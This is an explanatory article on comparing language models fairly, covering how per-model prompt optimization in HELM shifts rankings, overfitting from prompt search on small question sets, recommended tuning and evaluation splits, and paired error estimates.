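Aali and colleagues added automatic prompt optimization to HELM and tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on seven sets of questions, including GSM8K, GPQA and several medical tests. They used DSPy, a programming tool for building prompts, to compare HELM's usual prompt with four others:

- The same instruction in DSPy's layout.
- That layout with an instruction to reason.
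- BFRS, which extends BootstrapFewShot from the chess experiments by trying several sets of up to three demonstrations and keeping the best.
- MIPROv2, which searches for both demonstrations and a better instruction.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven tests. It leaves out the plain DSPy layout, which raised accuracy by only 0.9 points on average.

| Model | HELM's prompt | Instruction to reason | BFRS | MIPROv2 |
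|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 60.4% |

Each model's best prompt beat HELM's prompt by an average of 6 points, but the instruction to reason added 5.7 points by itself. The self-written demonstrations in BFRS added only about 0.3 points more on average. Qwen3 4B, the weakest model, gained the most from them, at 1.3 points.

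The order of the models changed on five of the seven tests. The next table shows two of these changes.

| Prompt | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, MMLU-Pro | o3-mini, MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o, GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM's prompt | 76.3% | 77.1% | 81.1% | 84.0% |
| DSPy's layout | 77.7% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 77.3% |
| Instruction to reason | 79.7% | 76.2% | 90.7% | 83.1% |
| BFRS | 80.1% | 76.5% | 90.4% | 84.2% |
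| MIPROv2 | 80.6% | 76.1% | 89.8% | 83.5% |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, o3-mini leads with the two prompts that don't include an instruction to reason, and Claude leads with the other three. This is probably because o3-mini, a reasoning model, reasons without the instruction. When the instruction is missing, the test compares a model that reasons with one that may not. When each model is given its best prompt, Claude leads by 2.2 points, only a little more than one standard error. GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead over Gemini on GSM8K is much more reliable, at more than four standard errors.

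Some large gaps between models nearly vanished when each model used its best prompt. On a test of medical calculations, o3-mini led Claude by 13 points with HELM's prompt, but Claude led by 0.6 with the best prompts. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3.3 70B led the much smaller Qwen3 4B by almost 20 points with HELM's prompt but trailed it by 0.1 with the best prompts.

The experiment limited responses to fewer than 200 tokens, so it may understate how much written reasoning could help. The researchers also ran each optimizer only once per model and test. A second run might have found a different prompt and changed some of the closer rankings.

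### Unequal effort and overfitting

Tuning the prompt for only one model can distort a ranking, even if nobody intends it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested this on embedding models. Giving one model its best prompt and the others their default prompts noticeably changed the leaderboard.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, Aali and colleagues raised Qwen3 4B's score from 65.4% to 78.8% by optimizing its prompt. They note that this slightly exceeds DeepSeek-R1's 78.4% on HELM's public leaderboard and approaches GPT-4o's 81.7%. But they did not optimize prompts for those models on this test, so the scores measure Qwen's improvement without establishing how it would rank if every model had an optimized prompt.

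Overfitting is most likely when a search uses few questions. For MMLU-Pro, the optimizers had only 35 training and 35 validation questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 56.5% on the test set with MIPROv2's prompt, 64.7% with HELM's prompt, and 68.5% with a simple instruction to reason. With 35 questions, the standard error of a score near 65% is about 8 points, so a bad prompt could easily have looked like the best one.

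Trying more prompts makes this worse. Suppose m prompts are equally good and chance makes their scores vary independently, with a standard error of s. The highest score will then exceed the true accuracy by an average of:

> expected excess = e(m) × s

Here e(m) is about 0.85 for 3 prompts, 1.54 for 10, 1.67 for 13 and 2.5 for 110. The excess is about 13 points with 13 prompts and 35 questions, and about 5 points with 110 prompts and 500 questions for a model that gets 60% right. In practice, the excess is smaller because all the prompts are tested on the same questions, but a score on the questions used to choose the prompt is still not a fair estimate of accuracy on new ones.

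Despite these problems, a shared prompt is still not neutral. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimizing prompts for each model changed both the rankings and which model a developer would choose, and recommends optimization as a standard step when testing models for an application. However, the researchers did not repeat their optimization runs or include recent reasoning models, and they concealed the models' names, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

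### How to run a sound comparison

Recent official guidance says the choice between shared and different prompts should depend on the purpose of the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. The document recommends scoring all models by the same rules, but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. It warns that poor prompting can hide a model's abilities, while too much tuning can exaggerate them. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited public comments on a related draft guide until March 31, 2026.

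To prevent overfitting, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five questions, for reading responses and finding obvious faults.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, for trying prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the testers do not look at until they have finished tuning.

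These proportions can leave too few questions for the final comparison. A quarter of the 446 GPQA questions in HELM is about 112. If two models each score around 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points, so even a 10-point lead could be due to chance. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more. Tests with separate training questions, such as MedQA and GSM8K, avoid this problem because testers can tune on the training questions and keep the whole test set for the final comparison.

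The prompt search for each model should also use the same optimizer, tuning questions and number of prompts. If prompt quality follows a bell curve, the best of 110 prompts will on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the best of ten. The same number of trials can still cost more for one model than another, especially if it writes much longer responses, so a report should state both the number of trials and the cost. A search can be affordable. Aali and colleagues spent less than $10 on even their most expensive optimization run. In Jeong and colleagues' study, each trial took 5 to 15 minutes on two or four graphics processors, so a full search of 110 combinations would take roughly 9 to 28 hours for one model and one test.

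The winning prompt may change if someone repeats the search, so reporting it alone is not enough. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that when several prompts have similar average scores, small fluctuations can change their order. A better report gives each model's scores on several shared prompts, the spread of those scores, and the model's score with a prompt tuned for it. On GSM8K, this would show GPT-4o ahead of Gemini on four of the five shared prompts, with scores spanning 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 6.9 for Gemini.

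One of the shared prompts should contain an instruction to reason and no examples. In the HELM experiments, almost all of the gain from BFRS over the standard prompt came from reasoning, but comparing only those two prompts would have made it look like the effect of the demonstrations. Testers should also fix or report how much reasoning each model does and how many answers they sample for a vote.

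If a prompt contains worked examples, a report comparing models should name the model that wrote them. Giving every model GPT-4's rationales makes the prompts identical, but only GPT-4 is then prompted with its own text. Having each model write its own rationales removes this difference, but the comparison then also tests how well each model writes examples. Running both versions would show how much the choice affects the results. The report should also state whether the models were given the correct answers while writing, and how many rationales failed the answer check.

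The scoring needs similar care when another model grades the responses. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the grading prompt and measured how often the models' ranking changed. On a test of factual correctness, positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts, and GPT-4o ranged from first to third. On a test of conversation, the order never changed. The paper used only 100 responses per task, and some of the models may have been close to begin with. A fair comparison requires the same grading prompt for all models, but a different prompt may still produce a different ranking.

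Finally, the error estimate should use the fact that both models answer the same questions. If only model A is right on b questions out of n, and only model B is right on c, then:

> difference in accuracy = (b − c) / n
>
> standard error if the models are equally accurate ≈ √(b + c) / n

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, only model A is right on 90 and only model B is right on 60. A's lead is 3 points with a standard error of 1.2, or about 2.4 standard errors. If both models score around 80% and the tester treats their results as independent, the standard error is 1.8 points and the same lead looks inconclusive. Publishing the results for each question, not just the totals, would let other researchers make the first calculation.
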